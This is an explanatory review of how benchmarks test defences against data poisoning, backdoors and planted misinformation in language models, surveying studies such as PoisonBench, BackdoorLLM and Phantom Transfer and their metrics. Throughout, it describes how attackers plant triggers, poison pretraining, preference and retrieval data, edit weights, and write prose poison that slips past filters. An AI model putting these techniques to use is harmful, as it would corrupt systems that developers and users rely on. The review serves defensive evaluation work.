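# Benchmarks for LLM defences against data poisoning, backdoors and misinformation

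## How do poisoning, backdoors and misinformation differ from prompt attacks?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Developers train it by feeding it a great deal of writing and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word well. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions, writes code or runs commands on a computer. Attackers try to make such systems misbehave, and researchers test defences against these attacks with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests with a fixed way of scoring.

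Most of these benchmarks use prompt attacks, which work only through text that the model reads at the time of use. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model breaks its rules, for instance by presenting a forbidden question as a scene in a play. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material the model will read, such as an email it has to summarise, and the model follows them instead of its user's instructions.

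Three other kinds of attack work differently. Data poisoning means placing chosen material in data that a model will train on, or that a system will later retrieve, to change its behaviour. For example, someone might fill web pages with praise for one brand of printer so that the next model recommends it. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only under a certain condition, called the trigger, which may be a word, a topic or a length of input. A backdoored coding assistant might write sound code except when a particular project name, its trigger, comes up. In a misinformation attack, someone puts false claims in training data or retrieved text so that the model states them or acts on them. A medical assistant might pick up a wrong dose this way and pass it on to a patient.

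In a prompt attack, the whole attack is in the model's input, so a tester can collect hostile prompts, run them and count the failures. With poisoning, backdoors and misinformation, the hostile act may have happened months earlier, in data that belonged to someone else, and a harmless prompt can bring out the damage.

### Where an attacker can get in

Training starts with pretraining, for which the developer gathers an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. An attacker can tamper with this data by publishing text online. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks that a dataset may circulate as a list of web addresses, so an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace the pages. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that an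 attacker who times the edits well could get changes to 6.5% of the English edition into the site's periodic snapshots.

Researchers state the size of such an attack as a poison rate, the share of the data that is poisoned, or as a poison count, the number of poisoned items. The two can give very different impressions of the same attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for a model with 13 billion parameters.

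Any such experiment also needs a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what the defender can see. Zhang and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who can insert documents with any content, up to 0.1% of the corpus in most of their tests. They also assume that the attacker cannot choose the order of the documents, knows nothing about the model's design and has no control over later training.

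After pretraining, developers use supervised fine-tuning to train the model on sample requests paired with good answers. These datasets are much smaller and better guarded, but Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get them from outside contractors, and an attacker might become one. They add that the feasibility of this has been studied less than that of poisoning web data. Customers can also be attackers at this stage. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker can corrupt the training data, introduce risky behaviour by tuning a model for a specific task, or erode its safety training through a fine-tuning interface alone, without seeing the weights.

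In preference learning, people judge which of two answers is better. Developers may use these judgements to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the main model to score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers may instead train the main model directly on the pairs, which is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). In both methods, whoever supplies the judgements can poison them. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a backdoor planted this way, in which one phrase later makes the model comply with any harmful request. It also cites work in which poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to cause harmful behaviour after DPO.

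*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a weaker result with far more poison, 10% of the preference pairs. After DPO, a Pythia model and a Qwen model favoured the attacker's answer on 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned training pairs, but they wrote what the attacker wanted on only 30% and 7% of new prompts. Favouring an answer seems to differ from producing it, and a test that measured only the first would make the attack appear nearly perfect.

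The people who rate a model's answers may also be members of the public. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack by ordinary users who can only write prompts and use the rating button. Hundreds of examples were enough to produce a measurable effect, which persisted when harmless feedback diluted the hostile ratings.

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a newer method, the model writes several answers to each task and a fixed rule scores them, for instance by checking whether a calculation is correct. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that GRPO uses no outside preference labels for an attacker to corrupt, although poisoning is still possible where untrusted machines generate the answers. However, GRPO does not necessarily remove backdoors planted earlier in training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*,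 poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus and then ran clean fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. They counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one of 32 attempts produced the hostile command. By that measure, one backdoor in their 4-billion-parameter model worked on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. A backdoor with a different trigger worked on only 10.5% by the end.

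*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) objects that much of the literature assumes attackers have access to the data. It points out that developers filter web text heavily and supervise the making of fine-tuning data, and that later training can dilute or overwrite poison from an earlier stage. The results of Hu and colleagues counter the point about dilution, at least for small models and one family of attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that three of their four attacks survived later training, but their jailbreak backdoor did not, so persistence appears to depend on the particular attack. The objection about access still has force, more for private fine-tuning data than for the open web.

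Training produces a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, which a start-up might download and tune on its own documents. Attackers can also exploit this practice. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can upload a backdoored model or a poisoned dataset and wait for somebody to use it.

Once the model is in use, an attacker no longer has to tamper with its training. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) gives the example of a model that names the wrong person as head of a famous company because an attacker has put false text in the document store. For this to work, the search must return the planted text for the target question,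 and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. Agents, which are LLM systems that plan and act through tools, may also consult a long-term memory of past work, so a false entry could steer tasks long after it was made.

The documented real-world poisonings involved systems that were older than today's LLMs and kept learning after release. According to NIST, Microsoft took down its Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than 24 hours of contact with users, and spammers sent millions of emails to disrupt Gmail's spam filter.

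### What each side controls and sees

NIST sorts attackers by four capabilities: control of training data, the ability to query the model, control of outside resources such as web pages, and control of the model itself. Defenders also differ in what they can access. A developer has the training corpus, while a company that rents the finished model sees only its inputs and outputs.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the defender can see |
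|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Their own prompts | The whole prompt and the answer |
| Prompt injection | A web page, email or file that the system will read | The hostile text, mixed with harmless text, and the resulting answer or action |
| Poisoned pretraining data, with or without a trigger | Some documents on the public web | For the developer, a corpus far too large to read; for a customer, only answers |
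| Poisoned fine-tuning or preference data, with or without a trigger | Some examples, labels or ratings | For the developer, a dataset small enough to inspect; for a customer, only answers |
| Backdoor through edited weights | The checkpoint, before the victim downloads it | The weights and the answers; there is no poisoned data to find |
| Poisoned retrieval store or memory | Some stored documents or notes | The stored items, the ones that the search returned, and the answer |
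| Misinformation attack | The claims in some training or retrieved text | Plausible prose, and wrong answers to ordinary questions |

The rows overlap. Souly and colleagues call backdoor poisoning a subclass of data poisoning, which is true of backdoors that come from data. But an attacker can also change the weights directly. Zhou and colleagues describe methods that alter chosen layers, or the internal representation of a single word, without retraining the whole model. A defence that only cleans data can't remove these backdoors. A retrieval store can also carry a backdoor. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) includes an attack that needs very few planted entries and no training.

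Poisoned data doesn't have to create a trigger. Of the four attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried, three used a trigger. The fourth made the model favour a product or get a fact wrong, such as which of two rivers is longer, no matter who asked or how they phrased the question.

Prompt attacks and backdoors can also combine. One trigger that Hu and colleagues tested is a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to leave on a web page or in a log for the agent to read. A prompt injection is delivered the same way, but this string contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions is unlikely to stop it.

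### Three things called misinformation

People use the word for three situations that need separate tests.

A model can learn false claims in training. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated this by replacing 0.001% of the training text with medical falsehoods, and the resulting models were more likely to spread medical errors. The error is then in the weights, so the model can repeat it when answering an honest question, even if its input contains no hostile text.

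False claims can also reach a model through retrieved text, as in the example of the company head, even if its weights have not been tampered with. Benchmarks for this case need to test how the model handles a document that contradicts what it learned or contradicts the other retrieved documents. If the planted document also contains instructions for the model, the attack is a prompt injection as well.

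Lastly, a person can use a model to write falsehoods for others to read, such as a hundred fake reviews. This is misuse of the model rather than an attack on it, because the model does what its user asks and the victims are the people who read the result. NIST lists "misuse enablement" among attackers' goals, but it uses the term for getting around the restrictions that an owner has placed on a system. If someone needs a jailbreak to get the fake reviews, the jailbreak is an attack, but the reviews are still misuse.

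To test for misuse, a tester asks the model for falsehoods and records whether it refuses. To test for the other two, the tester asks factual questions after someone has tampered with the training data or the documents, and records whether the answers are correct. A model could refuse every request for propaganda and still repeat a planted claim about a drug, so a single "misinformation" score would mean very little.

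### Where defences act

Zhou and colleagues divide backdoor defences into pre-training and post-training ones. For the wider set of attacks, it helps to consider what a defence works on, because that determines what a benchmark has to supply.

Some defences filter or change data before the model is trained on it. Dataset publishers can post cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that let downloaders check that nobody has altered a file. Developers can also remove suspicious documents, though NIST warns that finding poison in a large corpus may be very difficult, and the *TrojAI* report adds that simple detectors of odd-looking data failed against poisoned preference data. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting the training texts instead. It argues for acting early on the grounds that nobody yet knows how to effectively remove a backdoor from a deployed model once fine-tuning has introduced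 it.

Other defences inspect a checkpoint for traces of a backdoor, or repair it by pruning parts of the network or training it further on clean data. No repair method is reliable. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* notes that some backdoors resist supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on deliberately hostile inputs).

A third type of defence acts on the text that a system retrieves. Xu and Parhi describe TrustRAG, which groups the texts by similarity to remove malicious ones, then uses the model's own knowledge to resolve conflicts among the rest. That last step may be unreliable because it requires the model to know the answer already, and people tend to use retrieval when it doesn't.

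Finally, a defender can check a model's outputs. Alber and colleagues compared what medical models wrote with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between, for example, drugs and diseases, and caught 91.9% of harmful content. Their F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 85.7%, which implies that about one alarm in five was false.

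A benchmark therefore cannot test all of these with one set of prompts. Testing a data filter requires a poisoned corpus, and testing a checkpoint scanner requires both backdoored and clean models. The benchmark must also test each defence against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence. For example, if a developer discards web text that looks like a chat transcript, an attacker who knows this will write the poison as ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues found that poison in ordinary prose worked at least as well as poison in chat transcripts in most of their settings.

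### Why ordinary prompt tests miss a backdoor

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended outcome occurs. If 40 of 200 hostile prompts get a forbidden answer, the ASR is 20%. For a backdoor, they report the ASR with and without the trigger. They also measure utility, which is how well the defended system does its ordinary work, because a defence can reduce it. For example, a coding assistant might solve 70% of routine tasks before a repair and 60% after it.

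Only somebody who knows the trigger can measure the ASR with the trigger. A tester who doesn't know it has to hope to run into it. Suppose that the trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt per billion, and that the tester draws 10,000 prompts at random. The chance of meeting it at least once is

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{10{,}000}\approx 10{,}000\times 10^{-9}=10^{-5},$$

or about 1 in 100,000. For a 95% chance the tester would need roughly 3 billion prompts, and even then would have to notice one strange answer among them all.

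If the model behaves well on all of the 10,000 random prompts, we can conclude with 95% confidence that it misbehaves on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts drawn in the same way. But an attacker who knows the trigger sends it every time. Replacing the random prompts with a collection of jailbreaks changes little, because people wrote the jailbreaks to get around the model's rules, and an arbitrary trigger string is no more likely to appear in them than in random prompts.

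On ordinary command-line requests, the poisoned models of Hu and colleagues produced the hostile command in 0.0% of samples, at every size and after every stage of later training. On requests built like the triggered ones but without the trigger, the figure was at most 0.06%. General benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean model. Alber and colleagues likewise found that their corrupted medical models matched clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks. Those models needed no trigger, so a tester who knew which subject to ask about could have exposed the fault with a plain question.

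The one-in-a-billion figure is an assumption, and how rare a trigger is depends on whose prompts you count. Hu and colleagues also tested file paths containing a particular company's name. Such a path may almost never appear in a general collection of prompts, but it could appear many times a day on that company's own machines, without further effort from the attacker.

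## How much poisoned training data does an attack need, and can filtering stop it?

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. If so, larger models are safer, because they train on more data and the attacker must write and publish more text to reach the same share. Souly and colleagues tested this by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the corpus grew.

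They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

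The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model was turned into an assistant. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so it is low for ordinary prose and very high for random characters. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

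The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. For the smallest model on its standard 12 billion tokens, and for the largest on 260 billion, the poisoned shares were

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12\times10^{9}}=0.0035\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{420{,}000}{260\times10^{9}}\approx0.00016\%.$$

The poison was about 22 times more dilute in the largest model's corpus and worked about as well.

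Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. They resumed training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate.

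However, the figure of 250 poisoned documents applies to one very simple behaviour, tested in models that were not finished assistants. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues found that their pretraining attacks did not survive later training.

### A backdoor that survives later training

Hu and colleagues set a harder task, because their backdoor had to make a fully trained agent produce a particular hostile command. Their Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, were all trained on the same 100 billion tokens before later training on clean data. At the 0.1% poison rate, those tokens included about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment.

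These are the results at the end of training for the more effective of their two triggers, the file paths containing a company's name:

| Model size | Prompts with at least one hostile command in 32 samples | Lowest and highest of three training runs | Share of all samples with the hostile command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5% and 30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4% and 83.5% | 10.9% |
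| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9% and 96.7% | 50.9% |

The headline figure of about 92% comes from the second column. As 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, points out, it is not the chance that a single run produces the command. Suppose that each sample contains the command with probability $p$, independently of the others and equally for every prompt. The chance of at least one hit in 32 samples is $1-(1-p)^{32}$. Setting this equal to 0.927 gives

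$$p=1-0.073^{1/32}\approx0.079.$$

So a model that produced the command in only about 8% of samples could score 92.7%.

The measured average was much higher, at 50.9%. If every prompt had that chance per sample, practically none would get through 32 samples without a hit, but 7.3% did, so the backdoor must have worked often on some prompts and seldom or never on others. This variation raises the average needed to reach a given any-of-32 score, so 8% is the lowest average compatible with a score of 92.7%.

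Hu and colleagues defend the any-of-32 measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The measure is reasonable for judging how dangerous an attack is, but poor for comparing defences. If a defence cut the chance that a sample contains the command from 50% to 8% on every prompt, the any-of-32 score would fall only from nearly 100% to 93%, and the defence would look almost useless. The measure can also make a weak backdoor look stronger. With the rare string of characters as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 10.5% on any-of-32, but only 1.8% of its samples contained the command.

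### Why a test must report both rate and count

All three models were trained on the same poison in these main runs, so the amount of poison can't explain why the larger models were more vulnerable. A test that fixes only the poisoning rate may not rule out that explanation. Suppose a tester poisons 0.1% of each corpus and trains each model on 20 tokens per parameter. A 0.6-billion-parameter model is then trained on 12 million poisoned tokens, and a 4-billion-parameter model on 80 million. If the larger model is more vulnerable, the cause could be its size or the nearly sevenfold increase in poison.

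Fixing the number of poisoned documents instead lowers the poisoning rate as the corpus grows. Hu and colleagues kept both the number and the rate constant by using one corpus for all model sizes, but their smallest model then got about 167 training tokens per parameter and their largest only 25. No design holds everything constant, so a benchmark has to report the poisoning rate, the number of poisoned documents and the size of the corpus.

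Hu and colleagues also ran smaller tests in which larger models did get larger corpora. Poisoning with 250 documents, which was enough for the gibberish attack, never made the finished models produce the hostile command in any of five runs covering all three sizes. With 2,500 documents and the rare string as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of samples.

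It is still unknown how many poisoned documents the more effective trigger needs. On the 4-billion-parameter model, it was tested only with 250 documents and with about 500,000, so the attack could start to work anywhere between those two numbers.

The smaller runs also give less support to the idea that vulnerability increases with size. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the any-of-32 score was 0.6% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 20.8% for the 1.7-billion and 0.8% for the 4-billion. Each score comes from a single run, and chance has a large effect. Three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model at the 0.1% rate, differing only in random seed, ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. A benchmark that trained each model once could easily rank them in the wrong order.

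### PoisonBench and preference learning

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested poisoning in preference learning on 21 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The main experiments used DPO, and the two attacks each used a trigger.

The first attack, content injection, makes a model mention a chosen subject. The researchers poisoned 3% of a public dataset of human preferences so that the preferred answers mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. If $f$ is the share of answers that mention the subject, their two scores are

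$$\text{attack success}=f_{\text{trigger}}-f_{\text{clean}},\qquad\text{stealth}=1-\left|f_{\text{no trigger}}-f_{\text{clean}}\right|.$$

Here $f_{\text{trigger}}$ and $f_{\text{no trigger}}$ come from the poisoned model, and $f_{\text{clean}}$ comes from a model trained in the same way on clean data. If the poisoned model mentions Tesla in 60% of answers with the trigger and 3% without it, and the clean model does so in 1%, then attack success is 59 percentage points and stealth is 98%. Unlike an ordinary ASR, this score excludes mentions that would have happened without the poisoning.

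The second attack, alignment deterioration, makes the answers worse in one respect: helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty or instruction-following. The researchers poisoned 5% of another preference dataset, or 3,098 examples, by reversing which answer was preferred. A reward model then scored the trained models' answers for the chosen quality. With $r$ as the average score,

$$\text{attack success}=r_{\text{clean}}-r_{\text{trigger}},\qquad\text{stealth}=1-\left|r_{\text{no trigger}}-r_{\text{clean}}\right|.$$

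For content injection, attack success averaged over the four subjects ranged from 0.7 points for Yi-1.5-9b to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were not consistently safer or more vulnerable. In the Qwen-2.5 family, attack success was 8.0 for the smallest model and 78.3 for the largest, but in Llama-2 it fell from 66.9 at 7 billion parameters to 12.0 at 13 billion. The choice of subject could matter just as much. Attack success on Llama-2-7b was 4.3 for Tesla and 95.9 for Trump, so testing on a single subject could have made the same model look either robust or defenceless.

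Alignment deterioration was more even, averaging 13.1 to 30.9 points. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points depending on the model, and honesty fell by less than 12.

Stealth was above 98% for most models, but a failed attack also gets a high stealth score, as Yi-1.5-9b did with 99.4%. The score also covers only the targeted behaviour, so it can't show whether the rest of the model still works. Fu and colleagues checked this separately for content injection, on prompts containing the trigger. They used another model to judge whether answers were more helpful than the preferred answers in the original dataset. Clean Llama-3-8b won 71% of these comparisons, and its poisoned versions won between 49% and 56%. A user might therefore notice that the answers had got worse.

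The wording of the trigger also mattered a lot. With one trigger Llama-3-8b scored 5.6 for Tesla, and with another it scored 96.6. Paraphrases of a trigger still worked to some extent. In the helpfulness test the original trigger scored 48.0 on that model, and six paraphrases scored between 2.4 and 19.2. This might make a trigger slightly easier for a defender to find, but it also means removing one exact phrase from the input would not be enough.

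Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a line to the logarithm of $f$. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, with the rate $r$ written as a fraction, they got

$$\log f=143.37\,r-7.41.$$

If the logarithm is natural, each further percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions of Tesla by about four. The paper concludes that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. Its formula doesn't support this at low rates, because 0.01% poison raises the mentions only from about 0.0605% of answers to 0.0614%. This type of formula can't hold at high rates either, since the corresponding one for Trump gives more than 100% at a rate of 3%. The dataset stayed the same size throughout, so the poisoning rate and the number of poisoned examples rose together, and the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

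PoisonBench compares how vulnerable models are, and it includes no data filters. It comes closest to testing a defence when it compares five training algorithms on Llama-2-7b. The attack's average score was modestly lower with the most resistant alternative (22.7) than with DPO (30.0).

### What data filters catch

A developer can reduce poison by choosing sources carefully, for instance preferring trusted sites and giving anonymous web text less weight. A filter then examines the text itself. One simple type flags words that are unusually frequent compared with a reference dataset. Another uses an LLM to judge each example. A third converts each example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for unusual groups or outliers. A defender who has known samples of poison can also train a classifier to recognise more of it.

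These methods can work well on older attacks. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, a word-frequency filter and an LLM judge, on a dataset whose poisoned examples contained an odd inserted word. Both caught all of the poison, with false-alarm rates of 0% and 6% respectively. On a dataset about Israeli dishes that carried hidden poison, the word-frequency filter caught none of it, while an LLM judge told about the attack caught all of it.

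They then tested a new kind of poison in fine-tuning data. It gives a model a hidden bias towards a chosen target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom), although the training examples look like ordinary short answers to everyday requests. To measure success, they asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country and counted how often it named the target. Models they had trained on clean data almost never named it.

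None of the word-frequency filters or LLM judges caught more than 5.8% of the poisoned data, even when the defender knew the target and how the attacker had made the data. The filters flagged clean data about as often, so they essentially failed to tell the two apart.

The next table gives the share of answers that named the target after each defence, first for GPT-4.1 and then for GPT-4.1 mini. Random deletion is a control.

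| Target | A random tenth of the data deleted | LLM judge that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64%, 66% | 66%, 46% | 44%, 32% |
| Reagan | 80%, 78% | 64%, 68% | 60%, 24% |
| Stalin | 33%, 59% | 22%, 55% | 8%, 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50%, 36% | 56%, 32% | 44%, 52% |

Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from the judge and from paraphrasing as marginal. That seems to understate the effect of paraphrasing, which cut mentions of Reagan by GPT-4.1 mini from 78% to 24%. But paraphrasing did not work reliably, and the same model's mentions of the United Kingdom rose. Each percentage is based on only 50 questions, so differences of around ten points may be due to chance. Four filters designed to detect unusual groups or outliers also failed on GPT-4.1 mini. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison stopped the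 Stalin attack but not the other three.

Most of these datasets were entirely poisoned, so a filter that removes 6% of the examples leaves only poisoned ones. Few attackers could supply a whole dataset, though a dishonest contractor might. A version with a trigger, in which half of the 50,000 examples were poisoned, also survived the judge and the paraphrasing. The experiments therefore give strong evidence that these filters can't detect this poison, but weaker evidence about how much damage a small amount of it would do.

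When the researchers mixed in clean data, the attack's success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as effective as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. This contradicts the pattern Souly and colleagues found. One possible explanation is that clean examples rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so they do little to weaken it. An attack that instils a general fondness has no trigger, so every clean example may pull the model back towards its normal behaviour. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, so a benchmark should not assume that either rule holds for every attack.

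How good a filter has to be depends on which rule holds. If only the number of poisoned documents matters, the filter has to bring that number below a fixed limit, however large the corpus is. Suppose an attacker gets 2,500 gibberish documents into a crawl. A filter that removes 90% of them leaves 250, which was enough for the attack to work in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. The filter would have to remove 96% to leave 100, which was too few. With 25,000 documents, it would have to remove 99.6%.

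False alarms are also a problem at this scale. A filter that wrongly flags 3.6% of clean text would discard 3.6 million documents from a corpus of 100 million to catch at most a few thousand poisoned ones. A developer might accept that loss, but nobody could read through all the discarded documents to find out whether an attack had taken place.

The gibberish poison would probably be easy to filter, because ordinary quality checks should catch random tokens. Hu and colleagues' prose poison would be harder to filter. With the company-name trigger, it reached 92.7% on the 4-billion-parameter model, while poison written as chat transcripts reached only 3.2%. A filter that removed every transcript would therefore have stopped only the weaker attack.

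Hu and colleagues added this prose directly to FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web text, without running any filter on it. Their results therefore assume that the poison has already got past any screening by the developer. They cite later work that found planted content can enter realistic web-crawl pipelines, but how much of their own poison would get through is unknown. Plausible medical falsehoods would be at least as hard to filter out, since detecting them requires medical knowledge.

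### What a poisoning test has to specify

A test has to state when the poison enters training and when the tester measures its effect. In the strongest attack of Hu and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter model had an any-of-32 score of 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after clean fine-tuning, which taught it the chat format that the test used. One of the three runs rose from almost zero to over 80%. Someone who tested that run only before fine-tuning would have concluded that the poison had failed. The gibberish backdoor worked after pretraining but disappeared in later training, so someone who tested it only after pretraining would have made the opposite mistake.

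To separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data, the tester needs at least two series of training runs. One adds clean data while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed, and the other increases both in proportion. The tester should apply each filter in both series and record how many poisoned documents remain, what share of the remaining data they make up, and how much clean data the filter discarded. Each setting needs several runs because results vary so much, but this soon takes a lot of computing time. Pretraining one 4-billion-parameter model took Hu and colleagues four and a half days on 16 high-end processors.

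The test also needs a fixed schedule of later clean training, with measurements at several points. Souly and colleagues continued to train their language-switching models on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. Three ways of mixing in the poison had all produced a nearly perfect attack success rate before this training, but the backdoors faded at different speeds. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger by the end, so their ranking depended on when they were measured.

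Finally, the tester has to fix the number of samples per prompt and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Souly and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, and Hu and colleagues at 0.7. A benchmark that reports any-of-32 or a similar score should also publish the share of all samples that contain the hostile behaviour. Preferably, it should also publish the number of hits for each prompt, so that anyone can calculate the score for fewer samples.

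## What do benchmarks of backdoor defences measure, and what have they found?

When a filter misses the poison, or an attacker supplies a finished model, the defender has to deal with a backdoor already in the weights. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this situation, with eight attacks and seven defences. A version of it appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Later studies of repair methods have reused its attacks and scoring, so any weakness in the benchmark also affects those studies.

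### How BackdoorLLM builds its backdoors

Most of its backdoors come from fine-tuning a model on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. The clean examples pair ordinary prompts $x_c$ with good answers $y_c$. The poisoned examples pair prompts that contain a trigger, $x_b$, with the answers the attacker wants, $y_b$. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta(x_c),y_c)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}(f_\theta(x_b),y_b).$$

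Here $f_\theta$ is the model, and each $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss, which measures how far the model's answer is from the one in the data. Minimising the clean loss preserves the model's ordinary behaviour, minimising the backdoor loss trains it to respond to the trigger, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight.

Li and colleagues divide their attacks into four routes:

| Route | Attacks | What the attacker does | Intended behaviour |
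|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | BadNets, VPI, Sleeper, MTBA, CTBA | Fine-tunes the model on examples with a trigger | Wrong sentiment labels, hostile answers, forced refusal or compliance with harmful requests |
| Edited weights | BadEdit | Changes selected weights directly | Wrong labels or slanted answers |
| Altered hidden states | TA² | Adds a vector to the model's internal state while it runs | Harmful, toxic or biased answers |
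| Manipulated reasoning steps | BadChain | Puts worked examples with a false step in the prompt | Wrong answers to maths and reasoning problems |

The five poisoned-data attacks differ mainly in their triggers. BadNets inserts a made-up word at a random place in the prompt, VPI starts the prompt with a phrase naming a topic, and Sleeper starts it with a phrase giving the year. MTBA uses any one of these triggers in a prompt, and CTBA scatters all three through the prompt.

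For jailbreaking, the training data contained 400 harmful requests with a trigger and a compliant answer, and 400 with no trigger and a refusal, so half of the data was poisoned. An attacker who uploads a finished model can poison that large a share, unlike someone who plants documents on the web.

BadChain fits poorly in a backdoor benchmark because it acts only through the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. It also works better on more capable models, because the attacker's answer in the maths tests is the correct answer multiplied by a fixed number, which requires the model to solve the problem first. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-3-70B gave the attacker's answer 84.4% of the time and Llama-3-8B 44.8%. BadEdit showed the opposite pattern. On a sentiment task without worked examples, it succeeded on 99.5% of prompts with GPT-2 but only 60.7% with Llama-3-8B, which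 chose the attacker's label 48.1% of the time even without the trigger.

### Attack success with and without the trigger

As the BadEdit result shows, an attack success rate (ASR) measured only with the trigger can mislead. The trigger's added effect is

$$E=\text{ASR}_{\text{with}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{without}}.$$

For BadEdit on Llama-3-8B, $E$ is less than 13 percentage points. BackdoorLLM reports both rates for its poisoned-data attacks. These are its jailbreaking results, averaged over the five attacks:

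| Model | Original model, no trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, with trigger | Added effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21.1% | 33.3% | 84.2% | 51 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.5% | 10.3% | 89.8% | 79 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.1% | 36.0% | 84.4% | 48 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84.5% | 57.6% | 88.9% | 31 |

With the trigger, all four models look about equally compromised. But Mistral already complied with 84.5% of the harmful requests before the attack. Without the trigger, the backdoored version complied less often than the original, probably because the attacker's training data included many refusals. An attacker would gain much more from the backdoor in Llama-2-13B-Chat, which otherwise refused about nine requests in ten.

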